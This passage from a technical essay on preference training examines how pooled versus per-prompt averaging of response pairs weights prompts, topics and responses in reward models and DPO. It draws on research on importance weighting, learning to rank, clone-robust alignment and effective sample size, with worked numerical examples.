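Statistical methods can't determine which of these questions to ask. In an example from lecture slides on informative cluster size, a study of how many teeth need expensive treatment might weight all teeth equally, while a study of which patients develop diseased teeth might weight patients equally. The framework from Kahan and colleagues requires trial investigators to state how they weight people and clusters, but lets them choose the weighting. In preference training, a line of averaging code can determine the weighting even if nobody has stated a choice.

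Alignment has at least three plausible targets: the typical judgment, the typical prompt and the typical user request. Pooled averaging can weight judgments unequally because it counts pairs, and an annotator's ratings of nine answers expand into 36 pairs. Weighting prompts by their number of ratings would give the cooking prompts a third of the weight instead of 80%, and the caution coefficient would be +0.69. On a forum, one pair of comments may reflect thousands of votes and another only a few, yet each pair counts once.

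Per-prompt averaging gives each prompt equal weight, so each topic counts in proportion to its share of the prompts. This makes sense if the developer drew the prompts from real use. But if the developer wrote 90 medical prompts out of 100 because medical answers were hard to get right, that 90% share is poor evidence of what users ask.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, separate the distribution of prompts from the distribution of preferences given a prompt. A developer needs annotators to find out which responses people prefer, but could estimate the mix of prompts from usage records. Suppose users ask three cooking questions for every medical one. Weighting the topics in that ratio gives a coefficient of −0.51, which is close to the pooled result only by coincidence.

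| What counts equally | Cooking prompts' share of the weight | Share favouring caution | Caution coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 80% | 34% | −0.66 |
| Every rating | 33% | 67% | +0.69 |
| Every prompt | 10% | 83% | +1.59 |
| Every user request, if three in four are about cooking | 75% | 37.5% | −0.51 |

For a general assistant, weighting prompts by how often users send them is probably the easiest choice to defend, because it reflects the people who will use the model. But it ignores that a bad medical answer can do more harm than a bad recipe, which might justify giving medical questions more weight than their frequency suggests. Training could instead target the worst case over all possible weightings, but Kim and colleagues warn that this can put weight on highly unlikely prompts and make training too conservative.

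The choice is less stark for a large model than for one with a single coefficient, because a large model can recognise a medical question. How much the target matters in practice depends on how well the model has separated the topics by the time training stops.

### Do the weights wash out in large networks?

There is good evidence that the effect of weighting some examples more heavily can fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, standard networks classified similar fractions of test images as dogs whatever the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed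 on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not bring the effect back.

The effect of weighting fades because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores more extreme. For a pair with a large score gap z, the loss is roughly e^(−z), so multiplying it by 36 has the same effect as reducing the gap by log 36, or about 3.6. That reduction matters when gaps are around 2 but hardly matters when they reach 100. Earlier theory had shown that, for simple linear networks, the final boundary depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect.

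Preference data can meet this condition. Giving the responses scores in the right order fits any consistent ranking perfectly, however long it is. A perfect fit is impossible only if the labels contradict one another, either on the same pair or in a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the labels in the caution example contain no such contradictions, a large enough network could memorise every pair, including the medical pairs where people preferred the less cautious answer.

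But preference training usually stops long before the effect of the weights would fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, but developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four. Reward models are often trained for only one. *RLBFF* (2025) used a single pass for its Bradley-Terry models because such models are known to overfit beyond that, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also used one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls this common practice but notes that several recent projects did well with two or more, so it tried one, two and three.

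Stopping training early can matter even for a model that can separate the topics. Suppose the model has a shared caution coefficient plus an adjustment for each topic, all starting at zero, and takes gradient steps of size 0.1 under pooled averaging. The cooking pairs pull the shared coefficient down faster than the medical adjustment rises, so the model at first favours less caution on medical questions. The medical total takes 29 steps to become positive and reaches the correct +2.20 with enough further training. Per-prompt averaging instead teaches too much caution about cooking at first.

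Regularization can also preserve some of the weights' effect, though this argument is weaker for DPO. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. DPO's β rescales the log-ratios rather than penalizing large parameters, and for any positive β the loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the gap between its log-ratios widens. The argument that weights matter in DPO therefore depends mainly on training being short.

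Recent experiments disagree on whether weights change what a language model learns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an effect in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, kept the data fixed, and doubled the weight of the mathematics loss after a warm-up period. The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27, though even larger mathematics weights eventually reduced general knowledge. However, this was pretraining, where a model is far from fitting all of its data.

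Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found much less effect from reweighting when they fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They picked out the 2.5% of training examples that seemed most relevant to whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling those examples' weight or deleting them had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more. These results caution against assuming that heavier examples always teach more. But doubling the weight of 2.5% of a dataset raises its share only to about 5%, while pair expansion raises the share of nine-response prompts from 10% to 80%. Neither experiment used preference data, so they suggest that response counts could matter but don't measure their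 effect.

Byrd and Lipton also found that when they removed some of the images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and adjusting the loss weights to compensate did not restore the balance. The choice of training examples still affected the networks after the weights had stopped having an effect. Extra responses to a prompt add new examples as well as weight. A cooking prompt with nine answers gives the model seven more examples of how to answer a cooking question than a prompt with two, and dividing its loss by 36 leaves all of them in the training data.

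## How much does another response to the same prompt add?

Adding seven responses to a cooking question that already has two raises the number of pairs from 1 to 36. The extra responses teach a model something, but much less than you would expect from the number of pairs, because pairs from one prompt overlap. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one careless judgment about a response can change the results of all eight.

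The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores. Nine scores have 36 pairwise differences, but only eight are free, because adding the gaps between neighbouring scores gives the other 28. Likewise, in a ranking, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28 results. In the 100-prompt dataset, the nine-response prompts supply 80% of the pairs but only 47% of the free differences.

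### Counting in independent pairs

A rough way to measure the information in overlapping pairs is to calculate how many independent pairs, each from a different prompt, would estimate a reward model's coefficient equally precisely. Suppose the model has a single coefficient, for caution, and people in fact don't care about caution. Suppose also that responses to a prompt vary in caution independently of one another, and that people rank them as the Plackett-Luce model describes.

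| Responses | Pairs | Free differences | Worth in independent pairs, if split into pairs | Worth in independent pairs, with the Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 72 | 91 |

The information from a prompt's responses grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. Each additional response adds as much information as one to two independent pairs. A developer who treats the 36 pairs from a nine-response prompt as independent will calculate an error bar slightly more than half the correct width.

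By this measure, the 450 pairs in the 100-prompt dataset contain as much information as about 200 independent pairs. Pooled averaging captures only 157 pairs' worth because it gives the long lists too much weight for the information they contain, while per-prompt averaging gives them too little and captures about 110.

Even these figures overstate how much another response adds, because they assume that people feel the same way about caution on every prompt. If people want caution about home canning but not about salads, nine answers to a canning question mostly show what people want for canning. They show little about what people want for other cooking questions, and a tenth answer would hardly change that.

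### InstructGPT's overfitting problem

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran into this overlap between comparisons from the same prompt while training InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time to produce comparisons faster. When the team first shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones.

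Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to repetition. A response from a list of nine could be used in eight separate updates in one pass, and their reward models tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once. The model could probably memorise a particular response as a winner and so get its later pairs right without learning anything general about good answers.

Their remedy was to keep all of a prompt's pairs together as one element of a batch. With K standing for the response count, they give the loss as

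loss = −(2 / (K(K−1))) · E[ log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) ],

where E is an average over the comparisons in the dataset. The model no longer overfitted, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also became cheaper, because the model scored each response once instead of scoring it again for every pair.

Ouyang and colleagues give only overfitting and computation as reasons for the change, and don't mention balance among prompts or topics. Lambert later wrote that the same loss also prevents prompts with more responses from dominating. That is a fair description if a program applies the factor to each prompt separately, as in per-prompt averaging. But the printed formula places the factor outside an average over the whole dataset and doesn't specify how to apply it when K varies.

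InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about unequal counts, because it introduced the grouping and the factor together and explains the improvement only by the grouping. Shuffling the pairs would have spread each response over eight updates even if every prompt had exactly nine responses.

### Learning from the ranking as a whole

Overlap between pairs makes a long list less informative than its number of pairs suggests, but it need not bias what the model learns. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of known features. The paper assumes that people rank K responses according to the Plackett-Luce model and compares two ways of estimating the weights. One maximizes the probability of the whole ranking, and the other splits the ranking into all its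 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as InstructGPT did.

Both estimates approach the true weights as the number of ranked lists grows. Splitting the lists into pairs works because, under Plackett-Luce, the chance that one response ranks above another depends only on their two scores, so each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model. Treating the pairs as independent gives the wrong measure of how much evidence they supply, but it doesn't stop the pairwise estimate from approaching the true weights.

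With many lists, estimates from whole rankings vary less than estimates from rankings split into pairs. Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with three features, lists of four or nine responses, and between 10 and 500 lists. As the number of lists grew, the whole-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine. In the caution calculation, splitting also loses more information from longer lists, keeping about 94% in a list of four and 88% in a list of nine.

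The theory also suggests that new prompts matter more than extra pairs. The error bound for the split estimate shrinks as the number of lists grows, but longer lists don't improve it. The bound for the whole-ranking estimate even gets worse with longer lists, though Zhu and colleagues think this is because the proof is loose.

These results rest on assumptions that real data may not meet. The first is that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so fitting it requires no compromise between topics that response counts could influence. The second is that people rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model describes. Zhu and colleagues kept K small because people struggle to compare more than a handful of options, and cite a recommendation of no more than seven. A Reddit post with fifty comments is far outside that range, and the order of its comments comes from thousands of separate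 votes.

### Responses with only a few comparisons

Uneven data can also lead a model to overfit the items that appear least. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the difference in reward between the first two options. In the single comparison, the third option has a 0.27 probability of winning, even though it is worse.

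Whichever option wins that one comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises further above the loser's, so a fully trained model puts an infinite gap between the two scores. So the model will rate a worthless option as the best of the three more than a quarter of the time.

Pair expansion does less than it seems to to prevent scores from being pushed up without limit. The top response in a ranking of nine wins all eight of its pairs, so the loss keeps pushing its score up. Those eight wins may all come from one person's judgment, whereas the 1,000 comparisons in the example are separate judgments that can conflict.

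The remedy from Zhu and colleagues changes the labels as training proceeds. A label starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each pass, the program updates it:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · model's predicted probability.

This β is a step size, unrelated to the β in DPO. With β = 0.7, a label of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. With suitable step sizes, the scores for an often-compared pair reach roughly the right values before the labels have moved much. For a rarely compared pair, the scores move slowly and the label drifts toward 0.5 first, so the model ends up scoring the two responses nearly equally.

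Zhu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and defined the true reward. The reward models trained the ordinary way began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss of those trained with smoothing kept falling. Language models trained against the smoothed reward models also kept improving, but the true reward of those trained against the ordinary ones fell after a few thousand steps.

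The experiment didn't vary the number of responses per prompt. If smoothing works in a large network as it does in the three-option example, it could favour prompts with many responses. Their many pairs would change the shared parameters quickly, while smoothing could push the model toward indifference on preferences that appear only in a few two-response prompts before it had learned them. Pushing rare preferences toward indifference makes sense when the labels are noisy, but less so when a topic simply attracted few answers.

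### Near-duplicate responses

How much a new response adds also depends on how different it is from the others. Suppose eight of nine answers to a prompt are nearly identical and the ninth takes a different approach. Of the 36 pairs, 28 compare the near-identical answers with each other and teach little. The other eight all repeat the same comparison, between the common answer and the unusual one.

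The repetition can change which response a reward model scores highest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite. They assumed that the dataset compares every response with every other, and that people may disagree. At the lowest loss, every response x satisfies

observed average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λ · r(x),

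where λ is a positive constant set by the strength of the penalty. The averages run over all responses in the dataset, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself.

The equation comes from setting the slope of the loss to zero. Each comparison pushes a response's score up if the response wins more often than the model predicts and down if it wins less often, and at the minimum these pushes balance the penalty. The right-hand side rises with r(x), so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. But that average depends on which responses it is compared with, and adding a copy of one response gives every response another comparison against it.

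Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and three groups of people. One group, 40% of the population, ranks the responses a, b, c from best to worst. Another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. With some randomness in individual choices, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time.

| Response | Average win rate among a, b and c | Average win rate after adding a copy of c |
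|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

At first *a* has the highest score. Adding a copy of *c* puts *b* in the lead, because *b* usually beats *c* and *a* usually loses to it. This happens even though nobody's preferences have changed and the copy contains no new information.

The example depends on people disagreeing. If everyone chose according to the same Bradley-Terry scores, those scores would reproduce every win rate, and copies would have almost no effect beyond a slight shift from the penalty. With the three groups, no single set of scores fits every win rate, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends partly on the copies, much as the compromise between topics depends on response counts.

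Per-prompt averaging doesn't solve this. It reduces the weight of all of a prompt's pairs equally, so b is still compared with c twice. Duplicates could still determine what the model learns from a prompt, even if every prompt had the same influence.

### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Merging exact copies is easy, but it misses answers that differ only by a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues instead represent each response as a point in a feature space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. They multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both its responses, and the penalty on each response's score by that response's weight.

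In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very close to one of the outer two gives that pair weights of 0.025 and 0.395. The uneven split hardly matters because the two responses are nearly identical. Their combined weight is 0.42, only a little more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24.

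In the example with three groups, giving c and its copy each half of c's original weight would return the average win rates to 53%, 50% and 47%. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that adding a response changes the weighted method's scores by as little as desired if the response is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that people value similar responses similarly, and that each pair is compared enough times for the observed win rates to match the true ones.

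They also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote answers about food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator with the same cycle of preferences as the three groups. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered these topics. The other added restaurants, which is nearly the same topic as food. The ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The weighted model's average scores for the original three topics stayed about the same.

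This shows that the effect can occur with text, but not how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues chose the annotators' preferences to create a cycle, and they note that ordinary answers about Paris probably wouldn't divide so neatly by topic. Their method also requires choosing a feature space. They used embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), and the results held for several choices of the surrounding space. But two answers can have similar embeddings and still differ in the one detail that matters, such as the dose in a medical answer. The method would then treat a useful contrast as a duplicate.

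### Comparing answers to different prompts

When answers to one prompt are too alike to teach much, a developer can compare them with answers to other prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. It needs only a score for each prompt-response pair.

They argue that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, labels on pairs of responses to different prompts are on average at least as accurate as labels on same-prompt pairs. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality. In one of their calculations, annotators label about 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and this rises to 84% if the variance of the responses' quality is ten times as large. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same one, because some prompts tend to get better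 responses than others.

Sun and colleagues found that reward models picked better responses when trained on pairs of responses to different prompts than when trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. They used six language models, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and 40,000 labelled pairs per training run. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with errors added. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the existing reward model scored the picks.

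To control how alike the responses were, they then generated ten for each prompt and kept either the two in the middle of the quality ranking or the best and the worst. With the middle two, same-prompt comparisons often produced a reward model that barely helped, and cross-prompt comparisons improved it substantially. With the best and worst, cross-prompt comparisons helped little but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen responses differed in quality by about as much as the middle two, so ordinary datasets may be closer to the case where cross-prompt comparisons help.

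Comparing responses to different prompts would be harder for people than for the simulated annotator. A reward model scores every answer on one scale, so it can always rank a bread recipe against an explanation of blood pressure tablets. A person might find that comparison meaningless or simply choose the more important topic. Cross-prompt pairs also don't suit ordinary DPO, because the constant that depends on the prompt doesn't cancel between different prompts.

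Training a reward model on cross-prompt comparisons would also change how much influence prompts with many responses have. If both responses in each pair come at random from all the responses in the 100-prompt dataset, the nine-response prompts account for only a third of the appearances on average. Sun and colleagues used two responses from every prompt in their experiments, so they didn't test whether cross-prompt comparisons reduce the influence of prompts with many responses.

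## How can a loss be normalized so that prompts count equally, and what does that cost?

The usual correction for unequal counts multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks as the prompt's number of pairs grows. Web search researchers had developed this correction by 2006. Search engines also learn from lists, with a query in place of the prompt and documents in place of the responses, and human judges grade each document's relevance.

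### Weighting queries in web search

In *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (2006), Cao, Xu and colleagues started from Ranking SVM, which scores a document by a weighted sum of its features and trains on pairs of documents with different grades. To show how unequal pair counts affect training, they fitted one model to each of two medical queries and a third to both queries together. The third model was close to the one for the query with more pairs.

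Their remedy multiplies the loss for every pair from query q by

μ(q) = (largest number of pairs for any query) / (number of pairs for q).

Every prompt then has the same total weight, as in per-prompt averaging. In the running example of 90 prompts with two responses and 10 with nine, each pair from a two-response prompt would get a weight of 36, and each pair from a nine-response prompt would get a weight of 1.

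Cao and colleagues tested query weighting on two collections. OHSUMED, a medical collection, has 106 queries with about 152 graded documents each, and the number of pairs per query runs from under 1,000 to over 10,000. Query weighting alone ranked documents better there than the unweighted method. The other collection, from a commercial search engine, has 2,198 queries with about 34 graded documents each. Most of those queries had fewer than 100 pairs, and query weighting made little difference, which they attributed to the smaller spread in pair counts.

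That explanation fits the theory, since reweighting can't help much if the counts are already nearly equal. But the OHSUMED model also had 7 features while the web model had 426, and weights matter less in a more flexible model even if the counts are just as uneven. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more features might make the problem disappear. The counts could also be very unequal within a range of 0 to 99 pairs, because a query with 90 pairs has 30 times the influence of a query with 3.

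The evidence for query weighting alone is also somewhat weak. Cao and colleagues tested significance only for their full method, which combines query weighting with heavier penalties for mistakes near the top of the list. The full method beat plain Ranking SVM on OHSUMED with a p-value of 0.04.

The numerator of μ doesn't change the queries' relative weights, but in the running example it raises the total weight from 450 to 3,600. Ranking SVM also penalizes large coefficients, and this penalty becomes eight times weaker relative to the loss. A fair comparison with unweighted training therefore requires retuning the penalty or dividing the weights by their average.

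A year later, *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) introduced ListNet, which treats a whole list as one training example. Seminar slides on the method by Lam (2008) list bias toward queries with more pairs as one of the faults of pairwise training that motivated it. One version of ListNet uses the same kind of cross-entropy loss as the listwise form of DPO, with target shares derived from the grades. When all scores are equal, the loss for a query with n documents is log n, so a query with 200 documents has 1.35 times the loss of a query with 50, compared with 16 times under pair expansion. ListNet ranked documents better than pairwise methods did, but it changed the form of the loss as well as the balance among queries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the balance alone.

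In *Query-level loss functions for information retrieval*, Qin, Liu and Li (2008) wanted losses defined on whole queries because evaluators score search engines query by query. A lower loss over pairs therefore doesn't necessarily mean better rankings. The same mismatch arises if a developer trains an assistant on pairs pooled across prompts and then tests it with one score per prompt.

### Weights between pooled and equal

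Several other weightings fall between treating all pairs equally and treating all prompts equally. A prompt with n responses has m = n(n−1)/2 pairs. If each pair has weight w and all scores are equal, the prompt's share of the loss is proportional to w · m.

Per-prompt averaging uses w = 1/m, so every prompt has a total weight of 1.

Dividing by n−1 instead gives a total of n/2, which counts every response equally because each response appears in n−1 pairs. Dividing by n gives a total of (n−1)/2, which counts every free score difference equally. The two are easy to mix up because a developer who wants to weight prompts by their number of responses, n, has to divide by n−1.

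A developer who wants to tune the correction can use a power of the response count,

w = n^(−a).

Each pair's loss can be multiplied by a weight w = n^(−a), where n is the prompt's number of responses. Setting a = 0 gives pooled averaging, and a = 1 divides each pair's loss by n. Setting a = 2 brings the prompts' total weights close to equal, but a nine-response prompt still has 1.8 times the weight of a two-response prompt because the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, isn't exactly proportional to n². Using w = m^(−a), where m is the number of pairs, gives prompts exactly equal weights at a = 1. At a = 1/2, it weights prompts by the square root of their number of pairs, so a nine-response prompt counts six times as much as a two-response prompt.

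A cap leaves short lists alone and limits only the long ones:

w = min(1, c/m).

With c = 6, prompts with two, three and four responses have total weights of 1, 3 and 6. Prompts with more responses also have a weight of 6, including a forum post with fifty comments and 1,225 pairs. Unlike discarding pairs, capping the weight keeps every comparison in the training data.

Weights can also depend on the topic. If q_t is the share of influence that a developer wants topic t to have, the loss is

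loss = Σ q_t · (average of the per-prompt losses in topic t), summed over topics.

Giving each topic a set share of the loss requires a topic label for every prompt, and somebody has to choose the shares. In search research, *Ranking with query-dependent loss for web search* (2010) set a precedent by using different loss functions for different categories of query.

### The cost in effective pairs

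Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted pairs end up determining most of it. Survey statisticians measure this with a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective number of pairs = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the actual number of pairs. For per-prompt averaging, it simplifies to the number of prompts divided by the average of 1/m, which gives the earlier figure of 111 for the 450 pairs in the running example. The effective number is this low almost entirely because 90 of the prompts have only one pair. Even if the other ten prompts had a million pairs each, it would still be about 111.

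Per-prompt averaging reduces the effective number of pairs much less when the imbalance is mild. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 57.9% of the 2,243 prompts have two rejected responses and 33.6% have three. Averaging would leave roughly 4,800 effective pairs out of 5,386, a loss of about 12%.

Kish's formula does not account for the overlap between pairs from the same prompt. The last column of the table corrects for this overlap, counting the 36 pairs from a nine-response prompt as 10.8 independent pairs, as in the earlier calculation.

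| Weight on each pair | Nine-response prompts' share of the loss | Effective pairs by Kish's formula | Effective pairs, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled averaging) | 80% | 450 | 157 |
| 1/n | 47% | 268 | 194 |
| 1/√m, or a cap of 6 | 40% | 225 | 182 |
| 1/(n−1) | 33% | 191 | 168 |
| 1/n² | 16% | 128 | 125 |
| 1/m (per-prompt averaging) | 10% | 111 | 110 |

When the calculation accounts for overlap, pooled averaging is no longer the most precise choice. Dividing by n is more precise and comes close to the best possible figure of 198. Changing from pooled to per-prompt averaging reduces the number of effective pairs by 30%, while Kish's formula alone gives a reduction of 75%.

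Even 30% may be too high, because the table assumes that people want the same thing on every prompt. Suppose instead that preferences vary between prompts, with a variance equal to the error variance of an estimate from a single pair. The most precise weighting then gives a nine-response prompt only 1.8 times the weight of a two-response prompt, and the pooled estimate has 3.7 times the variance of the per-prompt one. So per-prompt averaging can be more precise even when response counts are unrelated to preferences and both averages estimate the same quantity.

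Equal weights also change which labelling mistakes do the most damage. The single label on a two-response prompt counts as much as all 36 pairs from a nine-response prompt. In the earlier example of a reward model with one coefficient for caution, trained on two-response medical prompts and nine-response cooking prompts, reversing one medical label changes the coefficient by 0.07 under per-prompt averaging and by 0.01 under pooled averaging. Mistakes in long lists matter less under per-prompt averaging. An annotator who puts the best of nine responses last reverses eight pairs, which have 1.8% of the total weight under pooled averaging but only 0.2% under per-prompt averaging. A developer who uses equal weights and has the budget for some extra labels should probably have a second annotator label the short lists.

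Topic weights can reduce the effective sample size far more, and Kish's formula can fail to show this when applied to pairs. Suppose the developer gives cooking 75% of the weight to match what users ask, and averages within each prompt. The formula gives 443 effective pairs out of 450 when applied to pairs, but only 18 effective prompts out of 100 when applied to prompts, because three quarters of the weight is now on ten cooking questions. The prompt figure is the better guide if people's preferences vary much between cooking questions.

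### Is it enough to put a prompt's pairs in one batch?

Lambert's RLHF Book describes the usual practice as putting all of a prompt's pairs in the same training batch and averaging them together. Grouping the pairs deals with the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers ran into. Only the averaging affects the balance among prompts, and only if the program averages each prompt's pairs separately before combining the prompts. Otherwise, larger batches make the balance worse. The nine-response prompts' share was about 56% with ten whole prompts per batch, but it is about 78% in a larger dataset with the same mix and 64 prompts per batch, almost the same as with fully shuffled pairs.

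A developer can also balance prompts without grouping each prompt's pairs, by storing the weight 1/m with each pair, shuffling the pairs and multiplying each loss by its weight. This doesn't protect against overfitting the way grouping does.

Many programs compute a weighted average by dividing by the sum of the weights in the batch, which can give prompts with many responses too much weight. In a batch of ten shuffled pairs, there is an 11% chance that all ten come from nine-response prompts. Dividing by their small total weight scales these pairs back up to a full-sized update. Over many batches, the nine-response prompts end up with about 21% of the weight instead of the intended 10%. Dividing by the same fixed number in every batch avoids this.

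### What training software does by default

Search software usually records which documents belong to the same query. XGBoost, a widely used library for decision-tree models, requires a query label for each document. XGBoost's *Learning to Rank* describes two strategies for forming pairs. One draws a fixed number of random pairs per document, and the guide says that one pair often gives reasonable results. The number of pairs is then proportional to the length of the list, so the nine-response prompts in the running example would have 33% of the pairs.

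The current default instead pairs the k highest-ranked documents with the rest of the list, which gives about k pairs per document on a long list. On a list no longer than k, it forms every possible pair. The number of pairs therefore grows quadratically with length for short lists and linearly for long ones. XGBoost also normalizes its ranking losses unless the user turns this off.

The XGBoost documentation warns about splitting a query's documents across several machines, because two smaller groups form fewer pairs than the whole group. Nine documents form 36 pairs together but only 16 when split into groups of four and five, so the split changes the query's weight as well as the amount of training data.

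CatBoost, another decision-tree library, lets the user set a weight for each group. According to CatBoost's *Ranking*, the library multiplies the weight of each generated pair by this group weight. If the library forms every pair, setting the group weight to 1/m for each query gives exact per-query averaging.

Preference data for language models often loses its grouping by prompt before training begins. DPO data commonly comes as rows, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the ordinary DPO loss as a plain average over comparisons. A training program that follows this formula uses pooled averaging, so it treats 36 rows from one prompt's list of responses the same as 36 rows from different prompts. The difference is easy to overlook because it often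 doesn't matter. For example, in the data that Khorasani and colleagues used, most prompts have only one distinct pair of responses.

At the start of DPO training, the loss is 0.69 under both pooled and per-prompt averaging, so a developer can't use it to tell which one a program uses. A small test with made-up scores can distinguish them. For example, if one prompt has nine responses with equal scores and another has two responses, with the preferred one scoring 3 higher, pooled averaging over the 37 pairs gives a loss of 0.68 and per-prompt averaging gives 0.37.

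### Evidence from language models

Some recent work on language models does give prompts equal weight when their response counts differ. Yuan and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on forum answers from SHP and StackExchange. They wanted to know whether training on people's preferences makes a model write less like a person. The models learned to reproduce the answers, with no pairwise comparisons, and a question with K answers gave each one a weight of 1/K. In other runs the weights favoured answers with more or fewer votes:

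weight of answer i = exp(λ · s_i) / Σ exp(λ · s_j),

where s is the answer's vote-based score, standardized within the question, and λ sets the strength and direction of the preference. The weights for each question still add up to 1, so a question with fifty answers counts as much as one with two.

Every run used this normalization, so the experiment doesn't compare it with pooled weighting. It does show that weights can affect a language model during fine-tuning. Compared with equal weights, favouring either the popular or the unpopular answers lowered the probability that the models gave to human answers they hadn't seen. When Yuan and colleagues assigned the same weights to a question's answers at random, the probability fell by at least as much.

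The random weights show the effect of unequal weighting most clearly because they don't systematically favour any kind of answer. The models probably fit worse because they were in effect learning from fewer answers. If the scores in a long list follow a normal distribution, Kish's formula gives an effective number of only 37% of the answers when λ = 1. This explanation is an inference from the result, which concerns weights within a prompt, but it suggests that the loss of effective data is a practical problem for language models as well as a statistical one.

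Khorasani and colleagues varied how much each prompt influenced training. Their method subtracts a margin from DPO's score difference, using a larger margin when annotators preferred one answer more strongly, and then divides the result by a number that a small network assigns to the prompt. When the result is near zero, dividing by a larger number gives the prompt a smaller gradient, so the number works partly as a prompt weight. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to judge its answers to 800 prompts. The version with learned numbers beat ordinary DPO on 65% of the prompts, while a version that used the same number for every prompt beat it on 57%.

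So changing how strongly different prompts act on a model can visibly change its answers, at least with one training run per version. But the network learned its numbers from how well earlier models' score differences matched the strength of annotators' preferences, and response counts played no direct part. The numbers also had to stay between 1/2 and 2, so two prompts can differ by a factor of four at most. That would offset only a small part of the 36-fold difference that pair expansion creates between a prompt with two responses and one with nine.

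## Which responses and pairs should be sampled, and what have listwise experiments shown?

A developer can also even out the prompts' influence by leaving out some pairs instead of weighting them. This takes less compute and needs no change to the loss, but it wastes labels. The rule for picking pairs can also change what the model learns from a prompt, as well as how much influence the prompt has. The table applies several rules to the running example of 90 prompts with two responses and 10 with nine.

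| Rule | Nine-response prompts' share of the pairs | Pairs used from a nine-response prompt | Responses used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair, drawn once | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| A new random pair in each of three passes | 10% | About 3 | 4.8 |
| Best and worst response | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| At most four pairs, drawn at random | 31% | 4 | 5.9 |
| At most four pairs, with no response repeated | 31% | 4 | 8 |
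| Every pair | 80% | 36 | 9 |

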